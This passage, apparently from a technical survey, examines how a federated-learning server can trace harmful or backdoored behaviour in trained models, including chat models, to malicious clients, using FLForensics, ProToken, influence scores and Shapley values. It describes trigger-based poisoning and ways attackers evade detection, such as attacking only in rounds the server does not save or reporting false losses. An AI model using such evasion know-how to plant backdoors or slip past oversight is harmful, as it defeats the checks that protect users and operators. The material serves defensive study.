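3. It repeats the calculation with an input that has nothing to do with the attack, such as an image of random noise, still with the label "bird". This gives the client's control score.
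4. It treats each client's two scores as a point on a plane and groups neighbouring points with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds the number of groups itself. It keeps only the groups whose average target score is positive.
5. For each remaining group, it divides the total control score by the total target score. It flags the group as malicious if this ratio is no higher than the ratio for all the remaining groups together.

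The control score helps keep honest clients with unusual data from being mistaken for attackers. A client with many photographs of birds makes the model more likely to answer "bird" for any image, so the client's target and control scores are both high. An attacker teaches the model to answer "bird" only when the mark is present, which raises the attacker's target score but not its control score.

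Jia and colleagues tested this on four image data sets and one of tweets. They usually simulated 100 clients, but 40 for the largest images, and made 20% of them malicious. In two of the three attacks, the malicious clients planted a trigger. In the third, they gave wrong labels to unusual inputs without a trigger. Over the 15 combinations of data and attack, the server flagged no honest clients in 12 and between 2.5% and 3.8% of them in the other three. It missed malicious clients in two combinations, 10% in one and 12.5% in the other, both under the attack without a trigger. The control score makes a large difference, since with the target score alone the server wrongly flagged between 10% and 16% of the honest clients in 13 of the 15 combinations. But Jia and colleagues picked one misclassified input at random for each data set, so these low error rates come from few cases.

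Storage needs were modest because the models were small. For a classifier of small colour photographs, saving 150 rounds of updates from 100 clients took 15 GB, or about 1 MB per update. With only ten saved rounds, the server still found every malicious client but wrongly flagged 3.8% of the honest ones.

Scaling the updates to length 1 removes both the update's length and the weight p_i from the score, so the scores no longer add up to the change in H. They measure how directly a client's update pointed towards the wrong answer rather than how much the client contributed. This probably explains why the results did not change at all when attackers multiplied their updates by anything from 0.5 to 40. However, a client whose update hardly moved the model can score as high as one whose update moved it a long way.

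The rule for flagging groups can accuse honest clients. The ratio for all the remaining groups together is a weighted average of their separate ratios, so at least one group always falls at or below it. If any group has a positive average target score, the server will therefore flag at least one group, even when every client is honest and the model has made an ordinary error. Jia and colleagues propose a preliminary check, in which the server concludes that the error was ordinary if the target and control scores are of similar size in every remaining group. The check correctly classified 48 of 50 errors caused by an attack and 49 of 50 ordinary errors.

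Attackers can also try to hide by behaving honestly most of the time. When they attacked every second or fifth round, the trigger worked on 73% of inputs and the server still made no errors. When they attacked every tenth round, the trigger worked on only 12%, and the server wrongly flagged 12.5% of the honest clients. Jia and colleagues conclude that an attacker can evade the method only by making the attack ineffective.

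That conclusion may partly reflect the timing of the attacks. The server saved every tenth round, and the attack intervals of 2, 5 and 10 rounds all divide 10. If the attackers' schedule started in step with the server's, they attacked in every saved round. The method did less well against attacks at random times, which are a fairer test. When attackers acted with a probability of one half in each round, their success rate was 55% and the server missed 10% of the attackers. At a probability of one fifth, the success rate was 20% and the server missed 35%. A 20% success rate may be enough for someone who can try a trigger repeatedly. An attacker who learned which rounds the server saves could do even better by behaving honestly in only those rounds.

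Jia and colleagues' proof that malicious and honest clients get different scores assumes most of its conclusion. Their definition of an attack requires that, in every saved round, applying only a malicious client's update would leave the loss on the target input no higher than applying only any honest client's update. The proof also assumes that the loss is linear near the current model. Under that assumption, a lower loss after the update is equivalent to a higher score for that round, so the definition already guarantees that a malicious client scores at least as high as every honest one in each round. Adding up the rounds gives the theorem. The part of the proof about the control score works the same way.

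Even if we accept the definition, the theorem shows only that malicious clients' target scores are no lower than those of honest clients with few examples of the target label. The scores could be equal, but clustering needs a gap between them. The theorem also assumes unscaled updates, whereas the experiments scaled them to length 1, which can reverse the order of the scores. If a malicious update of length 1 has an inner product of 0.1 with g, and an honest update of length 0.1 has one of 0.05, scaling leaves the malicious client's score at 0.1 but raises the honest client's to 0.5. The evidence that FLForensics works therefore comes from its experiments, which all used classifiers.

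A chat model has no fixed list of labels, so the server could instead score each client on a harmful answer and, as a control, on a harmless answer in the same format. A client that had only taught the model to write numbered lists would then score high on both.

### Tracing a single reply

In a chat model, the error to explain is usually a whole reply, in which each token depends on the ones before it. Gill and colleagues designed ProToken for this case. The server runs the merged model on the prompt again. For each token of the reply, it computes the gradient of the token's logit (its raw score before conversion into a probability) with respect to the outputs of certain layers. It then feeds the inputs of each such layer into every client's version of that layer, and takes the inner product of the client's output with the gradient. It sums each client's results over layers and tokens, and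 converts the totals into shares that sum to 1.

To save computation, ProToken uses only two layers in each of the model's last few blocks, where Gill and colleagues expect to find most of what is specific to the task. These layers are linear, so each multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. A client's weights are the starting weights plus its update, so its total is the sum of a part that all clients share and a part that comes from the update. Only the second part affects the ranking, so ProToken ranks clients by something very close to the first-order score. In this version, H is the sum of the logits of the reply's tokens, the server takes the gradient at the merged model instead of at w_t, and ProToken leaves out most layers and the weights p_i.

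Gill and colleagues tested ProToken on four language models of 270 million to 1 billion parameters, each trained on medical, financial, mathematical and programming data. Two of the six clients had examples in which a trigger phrase led to a fixed refusal. ProToken identified one of those two clients in 98.6% of tests on average, ranging from 40% to 100%. It did worst in the first round or two, before the model had properly learned the trigger. With 55 clients, 25 of which had examples with the trigger, it was right 92% of the time for one model and 95% for another.

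These figures are less impressive than they look. An answer counted as correct if it named *any* client with the trigger, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time with six clients and 45% with 55. The main comparison used only five test prompts for each combination of model and subject. The task was also easy, because honest clients had no reason to teach the model that refusal. A harmful reply that drew on several clients' ordinary data would be much harder to trace.

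The same baseline matters for another of their experiments, which measured how much the gradient contributes. Using one layer at a time, ProToken was right 66% of the time with the gradient and 36% without it. The second figure is barely above chance, though Gill and colleagues see a meaningful signal in it. Nearly all of the method's success comes from the gradient, which picks out the parts of each client's output that affect the token.

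Gill and colleagues also emphasise how cleanly the shares separate the clients with the trigger from the rest. Much of this separation arises because the conversion into shares uses exponentials. If one client leads another by 0.1 per token over 100 tokens, its share is about 22,000 times as large. A share close to 1 therefore doesn't measure confidence. Because the shares always sum to 1, ProToken also attributes a reply to a client even when the reply comes entirely from what the model learned before federated training.

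### How accurate influence estimates are for language models

Most of the evidence on large language models comes from centralised training, where researchers score individual examples and can check the scores by retraining. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and retrained it 400 times to measure the real effect of changing the data. They then calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects for four methods:

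| Method | What it uses | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | every step of training | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | models saved at several points in training | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | the final model, with a detailed approximation of C | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | the final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the influence function exactly by working backwards from the finished model through every training step. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, and removed random sets of 1% of its training examples. MAGIC's predicted losses had a correlation of 0.97 with the measured losses, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. A federated server could not run MAGIC alone, because the backward pass through each step requires the data used in that step.

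Results from Li and colleagues help to settle a dispute about why influence functions do badly on language models. They fine-tuned two chat models, each with about seven billion parameters, on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, then tried to trace harmful answers back to the harmful examples. When half of the data were harmful, the gradient methods ranked a harmful example highest more than 92% of the time for the Llama 2 model. When 8% were harmful, this fell to between 0.1% and 7.3%, although the fine-tuned model still answered 90% of harmful requests. Matching the model's internal activations on the answer with those on the training examples identified a harmful example about 98% of the time at either proportion.

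Li and colleagues blame poor approximations of C⁻¹ and incomplete training, but above all the definition of influence. They argue that it measures changes in parameters, which need not correspond to changes in behaviour. As evidence, they report that harmful and harmless training data moved the Llama model's parameters by the same distance, although only the harmful data made it unsafe. But an influence score multiplies the parameter change by a gradient of the behaviour, so it depends on the direction of the change as well as its length. MAGIC uses the same basic definition and predicts the effects of removing data almost perfectly, so the approximations are the more likely cause.

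One such approximation leaves out C and takes plain inner products of gradients. In *Under the Influence*, this was the weakest of three methods. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence with a certain grammatical feature from a training set and confirmed that the model then did worse on that feature, which let them check whether influence scores pointed to the right sentences. On average they did, but the results varied by feature. Among the ten highest-ranked sentences, the share with the right feature reached 86% for one construction but only 30% for another. For facts, it was at most 35%. For two of the four features, the scores were useful only after the researchers subtracted each sentence's influence on a nearly identical but ungrammatical test sentence, a correction much like the control score in FLForensics.

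Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, show how plain inner products of gradients miss the documents that taught a model a fact. They used LoRA to fine-tune a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. In one test, with 50 documents per fact and decoys that imitated the format of the questions, inner products recovered only 1% of the right documents. One cause was that the gradient of the usual training loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, so facts the model has learned well leave almost no gradient. The other was that averaging over a whole document dilutes the contribution of the few tokens that state the fact. After Yu and colleagues divided out the factor and kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document, inner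 products recovered all the right documents.

A server cannot apply either correction to a client's update, because the update is already summed over all the client's examples and tokens. But the vanishing gradient should matter less for updates. The gradient vanishes because researchers compute it after the model has learned the fact, whereas an update records how the client changed the model while teaching it the fact.

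The poor correlations in GPT-2 describe attempts to predict a retrained model, while the one-round score p_i g · Δ_i estimates the effect of a step that the server already holds, so they also don't directly measure how well the score works. Even for single examples, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, advise against reading influence scores as predictions of retraining. They interpret them as the model's response to giving an example more weight. An operator should therefore not rely on one-round scores to learn what the model would have been like without a client. To decide whether to drop an update now, the operator can compare the scores of a few clients with their exact leave-one-out scores. None of these experiments included that comparison for clients of a large language model.

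## Shapley values for the clients in one round

An influence score estimates each client's effect separately, so it cannot divide harm that several updates produce together. In the earlier example, hospital X's update and hospital Y's were each enough on their own to raise the number of harmful answers from 10 to 30, and the server needed a rule for dividing the 20 extra harmful answers between them. The most common rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group of cooperating players.

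### Averaging over the orders in which clients could join

For a coalition S, the server applies only the updates from S and measures the change in H:

v(S) = H(w_t + Σ_(j∈S) p_j Δ_j) − H(w_t)

Client i's Shapley value, φ_i, is the change in v when client i joins the round, averaged over all n! orders in which the n clients could join one at a time. The three hospitals can join in six orders. X joins before Y in three of them and adds 20 each time. In the other three, Y has already raised the count, so X adds nothing. X's value is therefore 10. Y's is also 10, and Z's is 0.

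Grouping together the orders that have the same clients ahead of i gives the usual formula:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. The clients in S can arrive before i in |S|! orders, and the rest can arrive after it in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, so the first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the clients in S come before i. An exact calculation needs H for all 2^n coalitions, which is 8 for three clients and 1,024 for ten. For larger rounds, researchers usually estimate the values from a random sample of orders.

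The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the change in H over the round.
- Symmetry: two clients that have the same effect on every coalition get the same score.
- Null player: a client that never changes v gets zero.
- Linearity: if H is a sum or average of several measures, a client's score is the same sum or average of its scores on those measures.

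If H is an average over 520 prompts, linearity lets the server calculate a separate score for each prompt from the same measurements and so find out which kinds of request a client affected.

The choice between Shapley values and leave-one-out scores depends on whether efficiency matters, because leave-one-out scores satisfy the other three axioms. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning*, drop efficiency because they only want to compare clients. They state that the other three axioms still determine the scores up to a constant factor, but leave-one-out scores are a counterexample. An operator has a reason to insist on efficiency when dividing up a measured amount of harm, but not when only checking whether dropping an update would help.

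The axioms also don't ensure that v measures the right thing. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2025) surveyed applications in *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics* and concluded that the choice of utility depends on the task.

### Harm that needs more than one client

Suppose three clients collude, and the model answers a dangerous request only if the server includes at least two of their updates. H is 1 if the model answers and 0 if it refuses. Removing any one of the three leaves the other two, so the model still answers and every leave-one-out score is 0. In every joining order, the second of the three to join changes H from 0 to 1. Each is second in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Adding harmless clients does not change these values if they don't affect the answer.

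If the model produced the harmful answer only when all three updates were included, removing any one of them would prevent the harm. Each leave-one-out score would then be 1, giving a total of 3 for one harmful answer, while each Shapley value would still be 1/3. Leave-one-out scores can therefore miss joint harm entirely or count it several times.

Some joint effects come only from the way the server measures harm. Suppose the model answers when its log-odds of complying are above 0. They start at −1, and each colluder's update adds 0.6, so the model answers only after two updates, when they reach 0.2. If the server had used the log-odds as H, each colluder's leave-one-out score and Shapley value would both have been 0.6. A continuous measure of harm therefore removes part of the need for Shapley values.

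Other joint effects arise in the model itself. With LoRA, the behaviour depends on the product BA. If one client's weighted update changes A by a and another's changes B by b, the merged adapter is (B + b)(A + a), which contains a term, ba, that appears only when both updates are included.

### From one round to the whole of training

Shapley's original formula assumes that we can measure the value of every coalition and that the order in which players contribute does not matter. Wang, Rausch and colleagues point out that neither assumption suits federated learning. A coalition's members would have to train again from the start to show what they would have achieved over all of training. A client's effect also depends on when it takes part, since updates usually shrink as training goes on.

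Their federated Shapley value avoids both problems by applying the formula separately in each round. The server keeps all the earlier rounds as they happened, forms coalitions only from the clients it selected for the current round, and gives every other client zero. It then adds up each client's values over the rounds. Clients don't have to send anything extra, because the server already has their updates. Efficiency holds in every round, so the totals for all clients add up to the change in H from the initial model to the final one.

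### How Shapley values relate to influence scores

When the updates are small, the server can approximate the Shapley values without measuring any coalitions. Write u_i = p_i Δ_i for client i's weighted update, and let Q be the Hessian of H at w_t. (The matrix C in the classical influence function was the Hessian of the training loss.) For a coalition whose weighted updates add up to u_S,

v(S) ≈ g · u_S + ½ u_Sᵀ Q u_S

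When client i joins S, v changes by

g · u_i + ½ u_iᵀ Q u_i + Σ_(j∈S) u_iᵀ Q u_j

The last term contains i's interactions with the clients that have already joined. Any other client j arrives before i in exactly half of all orders, so the average includes half of each interaction:

φ_i ≈ g · u_i + ½ u_iᵀ Q (Σ_j u_j)

The sum now covers all the round's clients, including i. The first term is the influence score from the previous section, and the second adds the effects of curvature. If H is linear, Q is zero and only the influence score remains. For this reason, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (*Rewarding the Heroes*, 2026) argue that a linear approximation makes Shapley analysis redundant, and they measure v by running the model instead.

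The second term takes little computation. The server multiplies Q by the round's total update once and reuses the result for every client, and standard software can do this multiplication without writing out Q. For small updates, g + ½ Q(Σ_j u_j) is very nearly the gradient of H halfway between w_t and w_(t+1), so the server can get second-order Shapley values even more simply by calculating the harm gradient at that point and taking inner products as before.

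The earlier example with g = (2, −1) shows how the three scores differ. With the extra term of 5 times the square of the change in the first parameter, H is exactly quadratic, so the formula gives exact Shapley values:

| Client | Influence score | Leave-one-out score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.183 | 0.200 |
| 2 | −0.067 | −0.050 | −0.056 |
| 3 | −0.200 | −0.267 | −0.222 |
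| Total | −0.100 | −0.133 | −0.078 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the actual change in harm, −0.078. The influence scores leave out curvature, and the leave-one-out scores count every interaction twice, once for each client in the pair. All three methods rank the clients in the same order.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) derives the same formulas for training on one machine, where the players are the examples in a batch instead of clients. An example's weighted update is then −η times the gradient of its loss, where the learning rate η already includes the division by batch size. Substituting this for u_i gives exactly the paper's first-order and second-order results. In-Run Data Shapley is the sum of an example's values over all training steps. The first-order version is identical to the ideal form of TracIn, an older influence method.

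For GPT-2, the first-order formula generally came within 10% of the actual change in loss in a step, and the second-order formula within 4%. The extra accuracy made little practical difference. Wang, Mittal and colleagues retrained the model without the training texts that, according to the scores, had made it worse. With either formula, it reached a given test loss in about 25% fewer steps. They also rewrote a training text as a new text on a similar topic and checked how highly each method ranked the original among about 320,000 candidates. Its average rank was 146 with the first-order formula, 142 with the second-order formula and 292 with a standard influence function.

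These figures apply to single training steps, whereas a client's update usually combines many. The relative error of the first-order formula grows in proportion to the length of the update, and that of the second-order formula with the square of the length. The second-order formula could therefore lose its advantage when clients train for a long time between rounds. It also covers only interactions between pairs of clients and cannot be applied to a count of harmful answers, which has no useful gradient. For the three colluders, a server that counts harmful answers therefore has to measure the coalitions.

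Both formulas assume that the server adds the weighted updates directly to the model. Some servers first pass the combined update through Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients. One client's update then affects the scaling of all the others, so the clients' effects are not additive even if H is linear. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) derives a first-order formula that uses Adam's rescaled step in place of the plain gradient. Clients can use Adam in their own training without causing this problem, because Δ_i already includes the rescaling.

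### What weights the clients have in a coalition

In the definition of v above, each client keeps its weight p_i in every coalition, as in Cheng and colleagues' method. Fan and colleagues instead average the updates within each coalition, so each client in a coalition of two has a weight of 1/2 and a client on its own has a weight of 1. The choice of weighting can change the sign of a client's score, as it can with leave-one-out scores.

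Suppose three clients have equal weight and H is linear. The first client's update would raise harm by 0.6 if applied alone at full weight, and the other two would have no effect. With fixed weights of 1/3, the Shapley values are 0.2, 0 and 0. With re-averaging, the first client adds 0.6 if it arrives first, 0.3 if it arrives second and 0.2 if it arrives third, so its value is 0.367. The total is still 0.2, so each of the others gets −0.083. Their values are negative only because their updates dilute the harmful one, although they seem to have made the model safer.

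The reverse case is worse for an honest client. If the first client would have lowered harm by 0.6, the other two each get a score of +0.083. A server that flags positive scores would then flag two clients whose updates did nothing, because the first client's update was helpful.

For n clients of equal weight and a linear H, the value under re-averaging is

φ_i = (1/n) [a_i + c(a_i − m_i)]

where a_i is the effect of client i's update alone at full weight, m_i is the average of that effect over the other clients, and c = 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. With fixed weights, the value is just a_i/n. For ten clients c is 1.93, so the comparison with the other clients counts for almost twice as much as the client's own effect. If a client's own effect is 0.1 and the average of the others is 0.5, its value is −0.067, although its update made the model more harmful.

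Re-averaging suits deciding payments, because it measures the value of the model that a smaller group would have produced on its own. Fixed weights are better for tracing harm in a completed round. They also keep the coalitions' models closer to w_t. In a round of ten equal clients, re-averaging moves the model ten times as far for a coalition of one as fixed weights do, which makes approximations based on small updates less reliable. The second-order formula above is valid only for fixed weights.

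### How well Shapley values identify attackers

Most experiments with Shapley values measure v on ordinary data, so they test only for attackers who also affect ordinary performance.

In a backdoor test by Wang, Rausch and colleagues, Shapley values found the attacker's clients more effectively than leave-one-out scores did. The server chose 10 of the 100 clients in each round, and the attacker's 30 clients mixed 20 backdoored images into each batch of 64. The trigger was a pattern of pixels in handwritten digits and a vertically striped wall in the background of colour photographs. Leave-one-out scores probably did worse because they measure a client's effect only when it is added to all nine others, whose updates can mask that effect. Both methods had more trouble with non-IID data.

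Dividing each round's scores by their overall size before adding them up improved detection considerably. Accuracy rises fastest at the start of training, which inflates the totals of clients that the server happens to choose early. Normalising corrects for this by giving each round the same influence, but it breaks the efficiency and linearity axioms. Normalising harm scores could do more damage than good. If two clients score 10 and 0 in one round and −0.01 and 0.02 in the next, their normalised scores are 1 and 0, then −0.45 and 0.89. The second client looks more harmful than the first, with a total of 0.89 against 0.55, because of a negligible change in the second round that may be noise.

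Wang, Rausch and colleagues also repeated the training while leaving out a share of the lowest-scoring clients in each round. Leave-one-out scores led to higher accuracy than Shapley values when the digits were non-IID and the share left out was small.

In *FedSV*, Otmani, El-Azouzi and Labatut (2025) built a defence that uses clients' Shapley values during training. The server estimates each client's value from accuracy on test images and smooths it over the rounds. It then sorts the clients by value, splits them into two groups, and merges only the updates from the higher-scoring group. They simulated 20 clients, of which between 4 and 10 were malicious. All 20 took part in every round, and each had images of only three of the ten digits.

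In Otmani and colleagues' reported results, the malicious clients reversed the signs of their model weights. Over 20 runs of 100 rounds, the model always kept at least 80% of the accuracy it reached without an attack. With 40% of clients malicious, its loss was close to the attack-free level. Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that keeps several updates, did about as well when given the exact number of attackers, but failed when about half of the clients were malicious. In one setting, it also rejected the few honest clients that had images of 0, 1 and 2, because their updates were far from the rest.

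These results are strong, but the attack is easy to detect because reversing the weights ruins the model's performance on ordinary images, which is what an accuracy score measures. Otmani and colleagues also tested backdoors and report qualitatively similar results, but they give no figures.

Their rule for splitting the clients also has a flaw. The server is meant to form two groups only if they fit the scores better than one group does by a set margin, but the experiments set that margin to zero. Two groups always fit at least as well as one, so the server would exclude some clients in every round even if all of them were honest.

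The method in *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026) reduced the weight of every malicious client to zero, both when 20% of clients were malicious and when 50% were, but it also gave zero weight to many honest clients with non-IID data. Simpler leave-one-out scores gave most honest clients an appreciable weight and malicious clients a small one.

Cheng and colleagues compared Shapley methods with Fed-Influence directly, with 30% of clients malicious. They report AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random malicious client as worse than a random honest one, where 0.5 is chance:

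| Attack | Fed-Influence | GTG-Shapley | HGS-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped diagnoses on chest X-rays | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Corrupted words in forum posts | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Pixel backdoor in handwritten characters | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

GTG-Shapley is an existing approximation, and HGS-Shapley is Cheng and colleagues' own method. HGS-Shapley groups clients with similar updates and estimates a Shapley value for each group by running the model. It then divides each group's value among its members according to the inner product of each member's gradient with the gradient of the validation loss. Members whose inner product has the wrong sign receive no share. The inner product is a first-order influence score, so HGS-Shapley's lead over Fed-Influence is not evidence that Shapley values are better. GTG-Shapley's lead over Fed-Influence, between 0.03 and 0.07, is a fairer estimate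 of what Shapley values add.

In these experiments, v is the loss on ordinary validation data, so HGS-Shapley could detect the backdoor only through its side effects on ordinary inputs.

To avoid using test data, Che, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CHG*, calculate v from the clients' updates and the training loss that each client reports. They aim to catch attackers who behave well until the model has almost converged, when honest and malicious updates are both small and hard to tell apart. They found that Multi-Krum stopped working after about 20 rounds of an attack that taught the model to label cats as dogs. Over the next 30 rounds, the attack succeeded 42% of the time on average. Their method roughly halved the success rate of backdoors compared with Krum and the trimmed mean.

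The method assumes that malicious clients keep a high training loss because their task conflicts with everyone else's. An honest client with unusual data may have a high loss for the same reason. A malicious client could also report a false loss, since the attacker controls its training and uploads. A server that measures H itself does not rely on losses reported by clients.

### Identical clients with different totals

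Fan and colleagues object that the federated Shapley value can treat identical clients very differently. They trained a digit classifier for ten rounds with ten clients, and the server chose three at random in each round. Two of the clients had exactly the same data. In 65% of 50 runs, these two clients' totals differed by more than half of the larger total. A client gets zero for every round it misses, so its total depends on how often and when the server chooses it. The digit experiments by Wang, Rausch and colleagues used 10 of 100 clients in each of 25 rounds, so about 7% of clients would never take part and would get a total of zero.

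Fan and colleagues' solution is to estimate what the absent clients would have contributed. Their completed federated Shapley value works as follows:

1. The server sets up a table with a row for each round and a column for each possible coalition of all the clients. With ten clients there are 1,023 non-empty coalitions, and in a round with three clients the server can measure only 7 of them.
2. In one round, usually the first, the server collects updates from every client, so that it has some information about each of them.
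3. It fills in the missing entries by approximating the table as the product of two much thinner ones, a technique that recommender systems use to predict ratings.
4. It calculates Shapley values from the completed table.

The third step works only if the table has a simple structure. Fan and colleagues expect this because clients with similar data should have similar effects, and a coalition's effect should change slowly from one round to the next. They prove that the table has this structure for convex losses, and show in experiments that this roughly holds for small neural networks. If the completed entries are accurate, clients with identical data get nearly identical scores. In their tests, such clients got closer totals than before, and the scores were usually better at finding clients with wrong labels.

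For tracing harm, though, the original value is the appropriate one. A client that missed round ten caused none of the harm in that round, even if its data were the same as those of a client that did, so its value for the round should be zero. The completed value estimates how harmful a client's updates tend to be, which is more useful for choosing clients for later rounds. It may also fail against an attacker who is active only in certain rounds, because the effect of coalitions that include the attacker would then change abruptly instead of slowly. A simpler correction is to divide each client's total by the number of rounds it took part in. This removes the advantage or disadvantage of being chosen often, but not that of being chosen early.

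### Effects that appear in later rounds

*Ripple Shapley* (Zeng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection, that a per-round value includes only an update's immediate effect. In the earlier example, such a value would miss the harm hospital X did by weakening the model's refusals before round ten.

Zeng and colleagues' solution to this problem is similar to the one Xue and colleagues used for influence scores. Zeng and colleagues score individual training examples and give each one two terms. The drop term is the example's immediate effect. The client estimates it with the first-order formula from In-Run Data Shapley, and the server multiplies the estimate by the client's weight. The ripple term tracks that effect through later rounds, multiplying it in each round by I − ηC, where C is now the weighted average of the Hessians of the clients' losses. To reduce the computation,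 they keep only the directions in which the loss curves most strongly. Training then took about twice as long as it did without scoring. Most of the ripple terms they plotted had levelled off after 20 rounds, so the server does not have to track every effect to the end of training.

Zeng and colleagues used their scores to weight clients and measured the accuracy of the resulting model. With mislabelled examples from unknown classes, average accuracy was more than 10% higher than with other methods. This shows that the scores are useful for weighting clients, but not that the ripple term correctly predicts later effects, because Zeng and colleagues did not compare the scores with the actual effect of removing data. They also did not report a test on backdoors.

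Their ripple term is also unsuitable for measuring harm in the finished model, because it adds up the example's effect on the loss after each later round, up to a chosen limit. Suppose an update raises harm by 1 and later training doesn't change that. With a limit of 20 rounds, the drop term is 1 and the ripple term is 19, so the total is 20 although the model is only 1 more harmful. To find the effect on the finished model, the server should keep only the term for the last round. Zeng and colleagues claim that their method preserves symmetry, linearity and the null-player axiom, but they do not claim efficiency.

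Zeng and colleagues also disagree with Fan and colleagues about identical clients. They think two clients with the same data should get different scores if one takes part early and the other joins only in the final rounds, because the early client had more influence on the training that followed. For tracing harm they are right in principle, since the aim is to find what each client caused, not what its data are worth. But an early update does not always have the larger effect on the finished model, because later training can undo it.

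The clients calculate their own drop terms and upload them with a summary of their Hessians, so a malicious client could report that its examples had no effect. The server could instead start from its own score for the client's whole update, p_i g · Δ_i, which does not rely on the client's report. But it would still need the clients' Hessian summaries to follow that score into later rounds.

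## The computing cost of scoring every client in every round

Most of the computation in scoring clients goes into measuring H, because each measurement requires running the model on the whole probe set. With the 520 requests in AdvBench, the model writes 520 answers per measurement. Exact Shapley values need one measurement for each of the 2^m coalitions that a round's m clients can form, which comes to 8 × 520 = 4,160 answers for three clients and 1,024 × 520 = 532,480 for ten.

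If each answer is 128 tokens long and the server generates 5,000 tokens a second, one measurement takes 13 seconds. Exact Shapley values for ten clients then take 3.8 hours per round, or 16 days over 100 rounds, excluding the time a judge needs to rate the answers. Log-probabilities of prepared answers are faster to measure because the model can process a whole answer at once. For a model with 13 billion parameters, one such measurement takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, or a few seconds on one current graphics processor. Exact Shapley values for ten clients would then take about an hour per round.

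Building the coalitions' models takes very little time compared with testing them. In *GTG-Shapley*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) timed the exact calculation for ten clients that trained a digit classifier, and found that testing the models took about 98.5% of the time. Most attempts to speed up the calculation therefore try to test fewer coalitions.

### How many measurements each score needs

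Wang, Rausch and colleagues calculate how many measurements guarantee a given accuracy in one round when the server estimates Shapley values from random joining orders:

m (2r²/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

Here r is the most by which one client can change H. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every client's estimate is then within ε of its true Shapley value. If H is the share of requests that the model answers, r is at most 1. With ε = δ = 0.05, ten clients need about 48,000 measurements, although measuring all 1,024 coalitions would give exact values for 2% of the work. Sampling with this guarantee becomes cheaper than the exact calculation only from 17 clients:

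| Clients in the round | Leave-one-out | Exact Shapley | Sampled Shapley with the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 11,500 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 47,900 |
| 17 | 18 | 131,072 | 88,700 |
| 100 | 101 | about 10³⁰ | 664,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | about 10³⁰¹ | 8.5 million |

The formula can require more measurements than there are coalitions because it counts every step of every order as a new measurement. A server that stored its results would never need more than 1,024 measurements for ten clients. The formula also assumes the worst case, and in most rounds no client changes H by close to 1. If r is 0.1, the count for ten clients falls to about 480, but an error of 0.05 is then half of the largest possible effect. Reducing the error to 0.005 brings the count back to 48,000, because the count depends on the ratio of r to ε.

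Wang, Rausch and colleagues also adapt group testing. The server measures random coalitions and uses the combined results to work out the differences between all the clients' Shapley values. By their analysis, the number of measurements then grows with (ln m)² instead of m ln m. This helps in large rounds, but they recommend sampling orders in small ones.

Influence scores require one gradient of H, however many clients there are, and one inner product per client. Computing the gradient takes about three times as long as measuring the log-probabilities alone. The inner products add almost no computation. With a 26-million-parameter adapter on a 13-billion-parameter model, those for 1,000 clients take about as much arithmetic as processing two tokens. Second-order Shapley values take about as much computation as influence scores, since they also require only one gradient.

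The method in *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* also avoids running the model for each coalition. The server trains a copy of the model on its own validation data and uses the resulting change as a reference update. A coalition's value is 1/(1 + D²/σ), where D is the distance between the coalition's average update and the reference, and σ is normally the squared length of the reference. The server can compute D for every coalition from the inner products between pairs of updates. Ten clients and the reference give 66 inner products, including each update's product with itself.

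To trace harm this way, the server would have to train the reference on harmful answers. Even then, D would include differences in the many directions that don't affect the harm, so the method shares some weaknesses with defences that compare updates with one another.

### Storing the updates

The server must also keep the updates if its operator wants to investigate later. *FedMomentum* (2026) calculates the size of one LoRA upload by adding the number of rows and columns in each modified matrix, multiplying by the rank, and summing the results across matrices.

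Published sizes vary with the settings. *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (2026) calculates two for a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, *Concordia* (2026) gives one for a Qwen3 model with four billion, and *FedSRD* (2025) gives one for a Llama 3.2 model with three billion. With ten clients per round, 100 rounds produce 1,000 updates:

| Model and adapter | One update | 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
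| Llama 2 13B, rank 32, two matrices per layer | 52 MB | 52 GB |
| Llama 2 13B, rank 32, all attention and feed-forward matrices | 250 MB | 250 GB |
| Qwen3 4B | 66 MB | 66 GB |
| Llama 3.2 3B, rank 64 | 389 MB | 389 GB |

The smallest model has the largest updates because its adapter has a higher rank and stores each number in four bytes instead of two. Any of these totals fits on an ordinary disk. With 1,000 clients per round, the totals rise to between 5 and 39 terabytes. Saving only every tenth round, as FLForensics does, would divide them by ten.

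A random projection would save far more space. The server multiplies each update by a fixed matrix of random numbers and keeps only the result, which might be 1,024 numbers, or about 2 KB. If somebody later discovers a harmful behaviour, the server can project that behaviour's gradient with the same matrix and estimate its inner product with each update. The estimated cosine between an update and the gradient has a typical error of about 1/√1,024, or 0.03. The true cosine may well be smaller than that, and the score would then be mostly noise.

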